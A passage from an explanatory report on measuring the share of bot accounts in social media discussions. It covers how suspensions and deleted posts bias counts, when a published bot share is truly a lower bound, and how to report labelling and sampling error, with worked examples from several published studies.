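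Enforcement has changed too much for one period's suspension rates to apply to another. According to Majó-Vázquez et al., Twitter mainly reacted to reports until early 2018, when it began looking for offending accounts itself. It flagged 9.9 million accounts in May 2018. In November 2022, a month after buying the company, Elon Musk announced an amnesty for suspended accounts, so an account suspended in 2020 may appear as active in a 2023 lookup. X has also said since 2023 that it prefers to limit the reach of some rule-breaking posts, which leaves the accounts in place.

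Some newer measures directly target automation, such as the removal of 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in July 2026 and the liveness check introduced that October. Meanwhile, Elmas notes that X's programme for sharing advertising revenue has given bot farms a reason to open more accounts. A rise in suspensions could therefore mean stricter enforcement, more bots or both.

### How removal changes the share

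Suppose 1,000 accounts take part in a campaign and 200 of them are bots. Before the researcher collects any data, 40 percent of the bots and 5 percent of the human accounts are suspended or deleted. That leaves 120 bots and 760 human accounts, so the bot share of the surviving accounts is 120 ÷ 880, or 13.6 percent. A perfect detector would still give 13.6 percent, although the share among participants was 20 percent.

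If p is the true bot share, r_b the fraction of bots removed and r_h the fraction of humans removed, then

surviving share = p × (1 − r_b) ÷ [p × (1 − r_b) + (1 − p) × (1 − r_h)]

Only the ratio of the two survival rates matters. The table applies the formula to the same campaign with different rates of removal.

| Bots removed | Humans removed | Bot share of the surviving accounts |
|---|---|---|
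| 10% | 10% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 5% | 13.6% |
| 80% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 20.9% |

The last row could describe a protest after which the police start arresting people for their posts. If many participants close their accounts while the bots stay online, the share of bots in the surviving data will be higher than it was during the protest.

If accounts disappear after collection, the researcher still has their account numbers and can report how many are missing. But a hashtag search made after the event returns no record of accounts that have already gone, so the dataset looks complete. Majó-Vázquez et al. cite an older study of Twitter spam in which up to 92 percent of the suspended accounts lost access within three days of the offending activity. A reporter who starts searching a week after a hashtag trends could miss most accounts of that kind.

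Posts can disappear faster than accounts, because removing a small number of busy accounts can remove a large share of the posts. Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano (2020), in *Down the bot hole*, used a published list of 171 million tweets about the 2018 American midterm elections. When they tried to retrieve the tweets in December 2019, a year after the collection ended, only 74 percent were still available. They also followed 943,126 of the accounts. By October 2020, Twitter had suspended 4 percent of these accounts, which had written almost 10 percent of the tweets.

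### Three treatments of missing accounts

Researchers who know how many accounts are missing still have to decide how to classify them. Published studies have variously counted them as bots, reported them as a separate class, or left them among the accounts that are not bots.

Deb, Luceri and colleagues (2019), in *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis*, counted suspended accounts as bots in part of their data. They ran Botometer on 1.13 million users who had tweeted about the 2018 midterms and got no score for 42,904, or 3.8 percent. Twitter had suspended 99 percent of these accounts, and the rest were private. Among the users they could assign to an American state, they assumed that the 1,019 suspended accounts were bots and the 14 private ones were human.

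Assuming that suspended accounts were bots had little effect there, because those accounts were only about a third of 1 percent of the users with a known state. Across the whole collection, the same assumption would have added nearly four percentage points to a bot share of about 21 percent. The researchers gave no evidence that the suspended accounts were automated.

In their study of Brexit tweets during the 2019 British election, Bruno and colleagues counted suspended users separately from bots because Twitter might have suspended them for reasons other than automation. At their chosen threshold, 5.6 percent of users were bots and another 8.6 percent were suspended. Counting the suspended users as bots would have raised the bot share to more than 14 percent.

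The third treatment appears in *Using Network Analysis on Twitter Data to Identify Threats* (Danaditya, 2021), a study of an Indonesian protest against a decree that opened the alcohol industry to investment. It reported that 3,586 accounts, or 21.12 percent of the network, were bots. The remaining 79 percent included suspended accounts as well as accounts the detector classed as human. A reader could easily mistake that remainder for the human share.

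Danaditya counted suspended or deleted accounts separately for only one suspicious group, whose members posted thousands of slight variations on the same religious messages with random four-character hashtags such as #fa17. Of these accounts, 23.99 percent were bots, 38.23 percent were not, and 37.78 percent had since been suspended or deleted. How the missing accounts are treated matters more here than in the other studies.

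| Accounts | Bot share if the missing are non-bots | Bot share without the missing | Bot share if the missing are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary campaign | 12.0% | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| Bruno and colleagues, British election | 5.6% | 6.1% | 14.2% |
| Danaditya, suspicious group | 24.0% | 38.6% | 61.8% |

For the imaginary campaign, none of these treatments gives the true share of 20 percent. Of the 120 missing accounts, 80 were bots and 40 were human, so any rule that treats them all alike will be wrong. Reporting them as a separate class is most informative, because readers can then work out the other figures, including the extremes.

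Researchers who collect posts live can also score the missing accounts from the profiles and posts they saved, as the Carnegie Mellon team did with the suspended accounts in its COVID-19 stream. This works only with a detector that accepts stored data. Bruno and colleagues could not score users whom Twitter had already suspended, because they used Botometer, which needed to look up each account's recent activity.

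### Suspension as evidence of automation

When the Carnegie Mellon team scored the suspended accounts, 73.4 percent looked like bots, compared with about 42 percent of all accounts in the stream. Bot-like accounts were therefore more likely to be suspended than others, but suspension was rare in both groups. The figures imply that Twitter had suspended about 1.7 percent of the bot-like accounts and 0.4 percent of the others.

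Bot-like accounts were about four times as likely to be suspended as other accounts. If the same ratio held in a campaign where 20 percent of accounts were bots, counting every suspended account as a bot would be wrong about half the time.

This study also applied the label "bot-like" generously. The team hand-labelled 200 randomly chosen accounts to test its detector. The precision, sensitivity and accuracy it published are consistent with each other only if about 84 percent of those accounts were labelled bots. Such a high share in a random sample suggests that the labellers defined bots very broadly or mistook many people for bots.

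Majó-Vázquez et al. came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They wrote that people ran the overwhelming majority of the suspended accounts in the 2017 elections, since only 0.67 percent were potential bots. But their test for a bot was very narrow and would have missed one that posted five times a day. An account had to take part on at least 70 percent of the campaign's days, post 20 times a day on average, and follow more than one and a half times as many accounts as followed it.

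The 0.67 percent figure is also questionable because some of the accounts counted may never have been suspended. The rule matched 2,349 of the eight million accounts in the study, and the percentage appears to be that number divided by the number of suspended accounts. The study gives good evidence that few suspended accounts were hyperactive throughout the campaign, but it does not show that people ran the rest.

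The British election data suggest that bots and suspended users were largely different groups. The share of bots rose steeply in the days before the election and fell quickly after it. The share of suspended users rose after the election, but only from about 6 to 9 percent, and did not fall back in the same way. Suspended users tweeted more than ordinary users, while bots tweeted less. About 7.6 percent of suspended users' retweets were of other suspended users, but only 1.2 percent were of bots. However, Bruno and colleagues could not give suspended users a bot score, so they could not measure how many were automated.

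Torres-Lugo and colleagues compared suspension rates for several kinds of suspicious behaviour. They used a paid developer feed that reported deleted tweets and withdrawn likes, and recorded 1.2 billion deletions by 11.6 million accounts in April and May 2021. In September they checked which accounts Twitter had suspended.

| Accounts | Number | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated groups that repeatedly liked and unliked tweets later deleted | 1,884 | 20.1% |
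| Accounts that deleted at least ten tweets on one day only | 7,938,077 | 7.3% |
| Accounts that deleted at least ten tweets on all 30 days | 27,065 | 6.4% |
| Accounts that exceeded the limit of 2,400 tweets a day | 1,715 | 0.76% |

The coordinated accounts were almost three times as likely to be suspended as accounts that deleted tweets on a single day, but four-fifths of the coordinated accounts still existed about four months later. Accounts that deleted tweets every day had higher bot scores than occasional deleters but a slightly lower suspension rate. Almost all the accounts that exceeded the posting limit survived, though some, such as Amazon's customer service account, may have had permission to exceed it.

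Suspension is even harder to interpret when a study combines it with voluntary deletion. Farzam, Moradi and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion Manipulation on Farsi Twitter*, treated both as signs of inauthentic accounts. They compared three divisive political discussions among Farsi speakers with four apolitical ones. The odds of suspension or deactivation (accounts that disappeared divided by accounts that stayed) were 1.06 times as high in the divisive discussions. Among the most retweeted tenth of accounts, the odds were 1.94 times as high in the divisive discussions.

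The first difference is tiny. The second is substantial, but one of the divisive discussions was about Iran's compulsory hijab law, and critics of the state may have closed their accounts for safety. Bot scores do not clearly support the automation explanation either. Among the same highly retweeted accounts, the odds of having a high rather than a low automation score were about equal in the two kinds of discussion (odds ratio 0.96).

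Elmas's query logs provide a different test because they show which accounts the public suspected. He identified 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on Botometer on the same day between 2020 and 2023. By August 2026, X had suspended 22.3 percent of them, compared with 12.1 percent of the 5,000 other checked accounts he looked up. After he adjusted for bot score, followers, number of tweets, political content and date, the odds of suspension were 2.28 times as high for the widely suspected accounts as for the others.

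The adjustment barely changed the result, so higher bot scores alone did not explain the higher risk. People may have noticed signs of automation that Botometer missed, but they may also have checked abusive or controversial accounts, which X would have had other reasons to suspend. More than three-quarters of the widely suspected accounts had not been suspended.

### How many bots escape suspension

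To find out how many bots a platform misses, researchers need accounts they can identify as bots without relying on suspension. A market in fake trending topics in Turkey provides them. To make a slogan trend, hundreds of accounts post it within a minute of each other, surrounded by random dictionary words, and delete the posts almost at once. Ordinary users have no reason to do this, so the pattern identifies automated posting much more reliably than a bot score does.

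Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, identified 195,116 such bots in a 1 percent sample of tweets from 2015 to 2022. By February 2023, Twitter had suspended 43,724 of them, or 22 percent. Another 36,733 could not be found, and the remaining 59 percent still existed. A researcher who used suspension alone to identify these bots would have missed more than three-quarters of them.

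Accounts that attacked more often were no more likely to disappear. About 40 percent were gone whether Elmas had detected them in one attack or in more than 20. Twitter seemed to remove them in large batches at certain times, and the operators then brought in replacements. Of the accounts that survived, 65 percent were more than a year old at their first detected attack. The operators had apparently kept old accounts in reserve or bought them from someone who had.

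Some of the accounts may have belonged to real people. Elmas's team gave the password of a test account to a phishing site advertised through the fake trends, and over the next six months the account took part in 563 attacks. If the operators also hijacked accounts that their owners still used, suspending those accounts would have removed genuine users along with the automated posts.

Most of the suspected bots among the midterm accounts that Luceri and colleagues followed had escaped suspension by October 2020. Botometer had flagged 184,545 accounts, and Twitter had suspended 38,164 in total. Even if all the suspended accounts had been flagged, 79 percent of the flagged accounts would not have been suspended. This comparison leaves out accounts that Twitter removed before December 2019, because their tweets could no longer be rehydrated. It also relies on Botometer's flags, some of which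 were surely wrong.

| Study | Accounts | Status checked | Suspended | Otherwise gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* | People and bots tweeting about COVID-19 | 2020 | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Majó-Vázquez et al. | People and bots tweeting about three elections | May 2018 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Luceri and colleagues | People and bots tweeting about the midterms | October 2020 | 4.0% | 3.3% |
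| Elmas, Turkish trends | Accounts that posted automated attacks | February 2023 | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| Elmas, query logs | Accounts that many people suspected | August 2026 | 22.3% | 18.9% |

The known and suspected bots disappeared much more often than participants in general, although many of them also had more time to disappear. Suspension is therefore a good reason to examine an account's stored posts, and a cluster of suspensions among accounts created on the same day is stronger evidence than a single one. But suspension is a poor way to label individual accounts as bots, because it includes people who broke other rules and misses most of the bots. A low suspension rate is very weak evidence about whether a campaign was automated.

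### Posts deleted within minutes

Looking accounts up again helps only if the researcher has already recorded them. The accounts behind the fake Turkish trends deleted their posts before the slogan reached the trending list. Twitter's trending algorithm did not account for the deletions, so the slogan stayed on the list and real users began to post about it. In one attack in February 2023, about 200 bots posted a slogan accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter and pushed it to first place in Turkey and eighth in the world.

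Suppose 1,000 bots start a trend in this way and 9,000 people then join in. Collecting every post live would give a bot share of 10 percent, but a search an hour later would return only the 9,000 people and give a share of zero. Rehydration could not correct this, because the search never returned the bots' account numbers. Most of the bots might still exist, but nothing on their profiles would connect them to the campaign.

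Missing posts have already misled researchers. According to Elmas, at least five studies included a hashtag calling for Syrians to leave Turkey and attributed it to genuine users. Bots had created the trend, but their posts were gone by the time the researchers collected data.

A filtered stream usually misses such an attack because nobody outside the operation knows the slogan in advance. Elmas began with the 1 percent random stream, which includes notices of deleted tweets. The stream contains only about four posts from an attack of 400 posts, enough to identify the attack but not most of the accounts. He also followed 5,000 known bots in real time. Whenever they began to promote a new slogan, he searched for it before the other bots could delete their posts. This added 17,800 accounts to the dataset.

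A detector run on these accounts later is likely to miss them. Of the accounts that still existed, about 9 percent had no tweets on their profiles. For 87 percent, the latest attack came at least a month after the last visible tweet. They looked dormant while being used to create trends, so an activity rule would have classed them as harmless.

Deletion can also hide how much an account posts. Twitter limited accounts to 2,400 tweets a day, but Torres-Lugo and colleagues found some that posted far more by deleting tweets. Among accounts that broke the limit repeatedly, the busiest posted more than 26,000 tweets in a day. A researcher without the paid feed can compare an account's tweet total on two dates, but the comparison shows only the net change. If an account deletes 150 tweets and posts 50 new ones, its total falls by only 100. Torres-Lugo and colleagues found that such comparisons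 underestimated the average number of deletions by 45 percent.

Few outsiders will have a complete record of deleted posts. A team that expects a protest can start a filtered stream of posts with the likely hashtags and store each account's ID number and profile as the posts arrive. If the team learns of a campaign only afterwards, it can at least check whether the random stream recorded an earlier burst of deleted posts.

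### Large removals with no audience

The number of accounts a platform removes can also be a misleading measure of a campaign's importance. In August 2026 X disclosed 200,000 accounts, of which 200 had posted about data centres. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, checked an archive of suspended accounts. He found 59 accounts with no engagement, and 90 posts under one hashtag.

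The headline number was about a thousand times the number of accounts that had posted on the subject, and the accounts Linvill found had attracted no response. If software ran those accounts, they would still raise the bot share of a small hashtag. A hashtag used by 59 bots and 541 people, for example, would have a bot share of almost 10 percent, even if nobody had liked, shared or answered the bots' posts.

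## When the share is a lower bound and when it is not

Suspensions, deleted posts and detection failures all hide bots from researchers, which can make a published bot share too low. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) suggested that researchers might have seen "only the tip of the iceberg". But the published share is not always a lower bound, because a count that misses many bots can still be too high if it includes enough people mistaken for bots.

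### The argument and its premises

The argument for a lower bound has four premises:

1. The method misses some bots.
2. Some bots disappear before the researcher collects the data.
3. The method cannot label some of the remaining accounts, and some of those are bots.
4. The method wrongly flags few humans.

Researchers who call their figures conservative usually mention one or more of the first three. The fourth often goes unstated, although the conclusion depends on it. For any dataset,

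true bots = flagged accounts − humans flagged by mistake + missed bots + bots among the unlabelled accounts

The first and third premises imply only that the last two terms are greater than zero. The number of flagged accounts is a lower bound if those two terms add up to at least the number of humans flagged by mistake.

The share is therefore a lower bound only if the method wrongly flags fewer humans than the number of bots it misses. A method that flags only 2 percent of humans would still flag 20,000 people in a campaign with a million human participants. If the campaign also had 10,000 bots, the count would be too high even if the method missed all of them.

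The second premise concerns accounts that are no longer in the dataset. Their absence lowers the estimated share only if bots disappeared at a higher rate than human accounts.

Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when most people had not taken a test and the tests missed some infections. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, argued that the reported infection rate was therefore too low, but they openly stated their assumption of the fourth premise, that everyone who tested positive was infected. They had good grounds because experts considered false positives very unlikely, and a study of rapid influenza tests had found that 99.5 percent of positive results were correct.

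With that assumption, the lower bound was easy to find, but the upper bound was hard. Manski and Molinari could conclude only that between 0.1 and 51.7 percent of people in Illinois had caught the virus by 6 April 2020. For bots, even the lower bound is hard to find. The figure corresponding to 99.5 percent is the detector's precision. Botometer's precision was 59 percent in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's main test and between 0 and about 4 percent in the hand checks of flagged accounts.

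Some methods produce counts that are not lower bounds. To test their Brexit results, Bruno and colleagues also tried thresholds that flagged a fixed share of users, from the top 1 percent to the top 10 percent. Such thresholds can show change over time, but one set to flag the top 10 percent would flag 10 percent of users even if none were bots. Musk's lawyers called their estimate for Twitter a "conservative floor", but according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*, the tool's maintainer, Kaicheng Yang, told the BBC that the figure "doesn't mean anything". Musk's side had not said what threshold it used, so nobody else could judge how many humans the estimate had counted as bots.

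### The Black Lives Matter study

The 2026 study of Black Lives Matter tweets by Li and colleagues is a good test case because it includes enough numbers to check each premise. The bot share is a by-product, since the team was studying whether contact with bots weakened the ties between human activists. On 6 June 2020 Americans held more than 700 protests over the killing of George Floyd. The team collected about 2.5 million tweets that contained terms such as "BLM" and "George Floyd", posted by more than a million users on 7 and 8 June.

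They linked two users if one had retweeted or quoted the other. They then kept only the core of this network, 92,078 accounts that each had at least two links to others in the core. When they rechecked these accounts in early September, human ties had thinned out more where there had been more contact with bots in June.

The team reused the two-detector rule from its Extinction Rebellion study, with a Botometer threshold of 0.65, and did not label accounts that scored between 0.5 and 0.65. The rule is less strict than it sounds, because only one of the team's own models has to agree with Botometer. In the earlier study, Li and colleagues used three such models. If each wrongly flagged 10 percent of humans, and their errors were independent, 27 percent of humans would be flagged by at least one model.

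The team did worry about false positives. They did not test thresholds below 0.65, because counting humans as bots would exaggerate people's contact with bots, whereas missing some bots was "more conservative". That is a reason to prefer a high threshold when studying the effects of bots, but it does not show how many humans were still counted as bots. According to the supplement to the Extinction Rebellion study, they chose the strictest threshold that did not sharply reduce the number of accounts available for analysis. A researcher who wanted a lower bound would choose a stricter threshold, even if it left few accounts to analyze.

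Bots made up 55 percent of the core at a threshold of 0.65 and 42 percent at 0.75. Li and colleagues describe the share as not sensitive to the threshold, but about 12,000 accounts count as bots only at the lower threshold. The 42 percent figure is the safer lower bound because raising the threshold can remove humans from the count but cannot add them.

Their checks also stop at 0.75, and the earlier study's results give a reason to test higher thresholds. Bots accounted for 45 percent of the Extinction Rebellion tweets and retweets at a threshold of 0.65, 33 percent at 0.75 and 11 percent at 0.80. Even a very strict threshold does not guarantee a lower bound, since scores vary over time. The Berkman Klein Center, summarising Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study, notes that this variation leads to errors in both directions.

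At the end of 2022, Li and colleagues collected tweets from late 2019 for their study of Extinction Rebellion. They warn that bots were more likely than humans to have lost their accounts or posts by then, and give the example of @xr_bot, a bot run by the activists themselves, which Twitter had suspended. They conclude that their estimate of bot activity might therefore be "slightly lower" than the true figure.

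Bots plausibly disappeared faster than humans, but the study cannot show this because it doesn't count accounts that vanished before the team collected its data. Among the remaining accounts in the Black Lives Matter core, about 69 percent of the suspected bots were still retweeting or being retweeted in September, compared with 60 percent of the humans. Long-lived bots would stay active like this, but so would committed activists whom the detectors had mislabelled as bots.

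### Bounds for the unlabelled accounts

The team labelled 50,982 accounts in the core as bots and 27,221 as human, which leaves 13,875 in neither class. If every label is correct, the only uncertainty is about these unlabelled accounts:

- If none of them are bots, the share is 50,982 ÷ 92,078, or 55.4 percent.
- If all of them are bots, the share is (50,982 + 13,875) ÷ 92,078, or 70.4 percent.

These are called worst-case bounds because they hold whatever the unlabelled accounts turn out to be. The published 55 percent is the lower of the two, so it is a lower bound for the core, provided the labels are right. The bound also depends on which of the study's counts a reader uses. A table in the supplement lists 103,050 accounts at the peak, of which 53,327 were active bots and 32,943 were active humans, which would give a range of 51.7 to 68.0 percent.

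An extra assumption can narrow the range. Manski and Molinari assumed that infection was no more common among people who had not been tested than among those who had, because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms. The equivalent assumption here would be that bots are no more common among the unlabelled accounts than among the labelled ones. Since 65.2 percent of the labelled accounts are bots, the upper bound would fall from 70.4 to 65.2 percent.

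Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on why the labels are missing. Accounts with mid-range scores are probably less often bots than accounts with high scores. If the labels were missing because the platform had suspended the accounts, the opposite assumption would be more reasonable, and 65.2 percent would be the lower bound.

### Bounds when some labels are wrong

The worst-case bounds say nothing about mislabelled accounts. Suppose the method catches 90 percent of bots and clears 70 percent of humans. These values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the method's error rates on this core. The correction formula then turns the flagged 55 percent into a true share of about 42 percent:

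| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 35,038 | 3,893 | 38,931 |
| Humans | 15,944 | 37,203 | 53,147 |
| Total | 50,982 | 41,096 | 92,078 |

The method misses 3,893 bots, as the first premise requires, but it also flags 15,944 people, so the supposed lower bound is 13 points too high. The answer matches the share at the 0.75 threshold only by coincidence. If the method still caught 90 percent of bots, it would have to correctly classify at least 88 percent of humans for the published figure to be a lower bound.

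A researcher who does not know the exact error rates can set limits on them instead. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) recommends setting limits on sensitivity and specificity, as an improvement on Manski and Molinari's approach of setting limits on how often a positive or negative result is correct. How often a result is correct depends on how common the infection is, so an assumption about it can amount to an assumption about the answer. Limits on sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem. If the method catches 80 to 90 percent of bots and correctly identifies 70 to 95 percent of humans, the true share of bots in the core lies between 42 and 67 percent. The published 55 percent is inside that range, so it could be too low or too high.

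The study's interaction data do little to show that the bot labels are accurate. During the protest peak, about 42 percent of interactions were between two suspected bots, 46 percent were between a suspected bot and a human, and 12 percent were between two humans. If the labelled accounts had interacted at random, the split would have been almost the same, at 42, 45 and 12 percent. A network of bots built to retweet one another would probably produce more interactions between bots than chance would. Real bots might mix this evenly with people, but labels that had little to do with automation would produce the same pattern.

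### Which way each error pushes

A bot share can be wrong for many reasons, and only some of them make it too low.

| Source of error | Effect on the reported share | Can a researcher measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bots | Too low | Partly, by hand-checking unflagged accounts; some bots will fool the checkers |
| Humans flagged by mistake | Too high | Yes, by hand-checking a random sample of flagged accounts |
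| Unlabelled accounts treated as non-bots | Too low if any are bots | Their number gives the largest possible error |
| Unlabelled accounts left out of the total | Either | Their number gives the largest possible error |
| Accounts gone before collection | Too low if bots went faster, too high if people did | Only with a record made at the time |
| Bots' posts deleted within minutes | Too low | Only with a record made at the time |
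| Sampling posts instead of accounts | Too high if bots post more than people, too low if they post less | Yes, given the sampling rate and each account's number of posts |
| Keeping only the core of a network | Either | Yes, by scoring a sample of the excluded accounts |
| Counting partly automated accounts as bots | Too high if the headline means accounts run mainly by software | Yes, by labelling a sample under both definitions |

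It is easy to point out that some bots may have disappeared before the data collection, but without a live record nobody can say how many. Estimating how many humans were flagged by mistake takes some hours of work but no special access.

Li and colleagues accurately describe 55 percent as the bot share of the core, but a headline that leaves out the word "core" can create a large error. If the 50,982 bots are correctly labelled, they support a lower bound of only about 5 percent for the whole collection of more than a million users. A reporter who wrote that at least half of the accounts tweeting about Black Lives Matter were bots would go far beyond the data.

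### Four claims that a lower bound might support

A statement such as "at least 20 percent were bots" can stand for at least four different claims:

- Software runs at least 20 percent of the accounts in the dataset.
- At least 20 percent of the accounts are run by software and pretend to be human.
- At least 20 percent of the accounts that took part at the time were bots.
- Bots wrote at least 20 percent of the posts.

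A figure can be a valid lower bound for one quantity and not for another. *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023) studied tweets about Japan's nationwide local elections and flagged 34,125 of 143,440 accounts, or 23.8 percent. Other users had retweeted 2,161 of the flagged accounts. Of these, 229 were authenticated, all belonging to local governments, politicians or news media.

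Software may well have run many of those 229 accounts. If so, they belong in a count of automated accounts but not of deceptive ones, because the public knows who is behind them. The 23.8 percent could therefore be a lower bound on the share of automated accounts but too high for the share of deceptive ones. Similarly, the suspension of @xr_bot made the count of automated accounts too low by one, but an account with "bot" in its name was unlikely to be posing as a person.

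Whether the share is a lower bound also depends on how much automation makes an account a bot. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* points out that many detectors treat any partly automated account as a bot. A lower bound on the share of accounts with some automation may therefore overstate the share run mainly by software.

If 100 of the accounts that survive a year after a protest are certainly bots that posted during it, at least 100 bots took part. But the bots' share of the surviving accounts is not necessarily a lower bound on their share during the protest, because people may have closed their accounts at a higher rate than bots disappeared, which would raise the bots' share.

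A late count can also be too low. *Dissecting a Social Botnet* (2016) followed a network of 130 bots that tweeted about Syria for 35 weeks, until Twitter suspended them. A search after that date would have found none of them, giving a valid but useless lower bound of zero on the number that had taken part.

In the Japanese election data, flagged accounts wrote 37.4 percent of the tweets, and this figure can be too high even when the share of accounts is too low. Suppose 5,000 of the flagged accounts were human and the method had missed 6,000 bots. The true share of accounts would be 24.5 percent, slightly above the reported 23.8 percent. If those humans had posted ten times each and the missed bots twice each, bots would have written only 28.8 percent of the tweets. Detectors often mistake very active people for bots, so this pattern of errors is realistic.

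In the Black Lives Matter study, suspected bots were involved in about 88 percent of interactions in the core during the peak. That figure includes every case of a human retweeting a bot or a bot retweeting a human, so it too is different from the share of posts that bots wrote.

### Counting only confirmed bots

The lower bound that needs the fewest assumptions is the number of bots confirmed by hand divided by the number of accounts in the dataset. Accounts that nobody checked, that reviewers could not classify, or that had disappeared stay in the total and count as non-bots. The result can be too high only if reviewers mistook people for bots or the total omits accounts it should include.

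Reviewers can reduce the first risk by requiring positive evidence of automation, such as posts sent through an automatic feed or hundreds of replies that follow the same template. A missing profile picture or many retweets would not be enough. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* recommends that several people label the accounts independently, following published rules.

Counting only bots that someone has confirmed by examining the account gives a very low share in a large dataset. Gallwitz and Kreil checked flagged accounts from the vaccine study by Dunn and colleagues and confirmed 5 as bots. The study included 5.1 million accounts, so the share is about one in a million.

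A researcher who draws the checked accounts at random, or at regular intervals from a list, can extend the result to all the flagged accounts. The lower bound is then

lower bound = fraction of the checked accounts confirmed as bots × flagged share

Multiplying the share of accounts flagged as bots by the fraction confirmed in a sample of them gives an estimated lower bound. This method adds some sampling error but assumes nothing about the unflagged accounts beyond counting them as non-bots. If the 11 accounts that no longer existed count as unconfirmed, Gallwitz and Kreil confirmed 5 of the 132 accounts in the vaccine sample, or 3.8 percent. The vaccine study had flagged 3.9 percent of its accounts, so the lower bound is about 0.15 percent.

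*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* criticises Gallwitz and Kreil for ignoring suspended accounts in some analyses and treating them as human in others. Consistent treatment would be better, but it would make little difference here. Even if all 11 missing accounts were bots, the flagged accounts would contain about 24,000 bots, or 0.5 percent of the dataset, far below the published 3.9 percent.

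The same check gives a lower bound of zero for deceptive bots. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, none of the five confirmed bots posed as a person to influence the vaccine debate.

Detection has been much more accurate in other checks. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of earlier estimates, describes a campaign in which a detection model flagged about 18 percent of the users. A manual check confirmed 13 of 15 flagged accounts. If those 15 were a fair sample, the lower bound would be about 16 percent, close to the published figure. Fifteen accounts are too few to rely on heavily, but the result differs enough from the vaccine data to show why each campaign needs its own check.

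If reviewers confirmed that half of a random sample of flagged accounts in the Black Lives Matter core were bots, the lower bound on the core's bot share would be 28 percent. They would have to confirm about 90 percent of the sample to support the claim that at least half of the core were bots.

### Conservative, or close to zero?

Researchers who call their figures conservative are mostly concerned with different errors than critics who suspect the true share is near zero. Varol and colleagues worried about bots that fooled their annotators, and Li and colleagues about bots that disappeared before data collection. Gallwitz and Kreil, whose best guess was that none of the German parties' followers were bots, worried about people mistakenly flagged as bots.

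*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* gives another good reason to doubt that any count of bots is complete. Bots usually belong to networks run by one operator, and researchers know neither how many of these networks remain undiscovered nor how large they are. This does not support a particular lower bound, though, because the number of hidden bots is unknown and cannot be compared with the measured number of people mislabelled as bots.

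Zero is a poor estimate of the share of automated accounts in political discussion generally. Gallwitz and Kreil write that they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot, but operators used large numbers of automated accounts in the Syrian network and in Turkey's fake trends. Researchers identified the Turkish bots by their pattern of posting and deleting, so that case is not evidence that counts based on Botometer are accurate. High and low estimates could both be right for different datasets, with many bots in a Turkish trend and hardly any among the followers of a German party.

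Hand-checking a random sample of flagged accounts would settle much of the dispute for a given dataset. The check gives a lower bound on the share of bots, as described above. It also gives an upper bound if, as Gallwitz and Kreil assume, the detector does no worse than chance, because the true share then cannot exceed the fraction of flagged accounts that are bots. The table applies this method to the Black Lives Matter core, ignoring sampling error.

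| Flagged accounts that prove to be bots | Lower bound | Upper bound | Is the published 55 percent a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 53% | 95% | Probably |
| 70% | 39% | 70% | Undecided |
| 40% | 22% | 40% | No, it is too high |
| 4% | 2% | 4% | No, it is far too high |

If fewer than 55 percent of the flagged accounts were bots, the lower-bound claim would be false. If the fraction were higher, the claim would depend on how many of the 41,096 unflagged accounts were bots, and reviewers would need a random sample of those too. For example, if 10 percent of the flagged accounts were human, the published figure would be a lower bound only if at least 12 percent of the unflagged accounts were bots. If 30 percent were human, that minimum would rise to 37 percent.

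Hand checks cannot show how many bots were missed if those bots look exactly like people. Someone who believes there are many such bots can dismiss any search that fails to find them. Login and device records from the platform, or an operator's own list of accounts, would be more convincing because they do not depend on how an account looks. For accounts that disappeared before the data was collected, the best evidence would be a stream of posts recorded during the protest, which would show how many of them had behaved like bots.

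Once a journal accepts their paper, Li and colleagues plan to publish the IDs of the tweets they collected and the network files that label each account as bot or human. Others could then check a random sample of a few hundred of the 50,982 flagged accounts. Some accounts will have disappeared since 2020, and a reviewer who wants a lower bound will have to count those as unconfirmed.

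## How to report the uncertainty of a bot share

If reviewers check a few hundred random accounts and confirm 60 percent of them as bots, another few hundred random accounts might have given 57 or 64 percent. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. News reports often mention only this kind of error, which is easy to calculate but is usually the smallest kind in a large dataset.

### Why a narrow interval can miss the truth

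Suppose a researcher draws a million accounts at random from a huge discussion in which 20 percent of accounts are bots. The researcher uses the method from the first section, which catches 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 15 percent of humans, so it flags 30 percent of the accounts. The usual 95 percent confidence interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000,000)

or 29.9 to 30.1 percent. If the researcher repeated the draw many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the share that this method would flag in the whole discussion. That share is 30 percent, and the interval locates it very precisely. The bot share is ten points lower.

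Collecting more accounts would narrow the interval but leave the estimate wrong. Even with every account in the discussion, and therefore no sampling error, the estimate would still be 30 percent.

Four other kinds of error do not shrink as the dataset grows. Labelling error, in which a tool or a person gives an account the wrong label, causes the ten-point gap here. The choice of threshold can matter just as much. The Black Lives Matter core studied by Li and colleagues had 92,078 accounts, so sampling error was only about 0.3 points either way, but raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 lowered the bot share by 13 points. Scores also drift, so the same tool can flag different accounts a month later. Finally, some accounts are missing. In the suspicious group from the Indonesian protest, changing only how missing accounts are treated could move the bot share from 24 to 62 percent.

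Researchers should report each source of error separately, because each needs a different remedy. Checking more accounts by hand, for example, reduces the uncertainty about a bot-detection tool's mistakes but not the uncertainty about accounts that no longer exist.

### Intervals for a hand check

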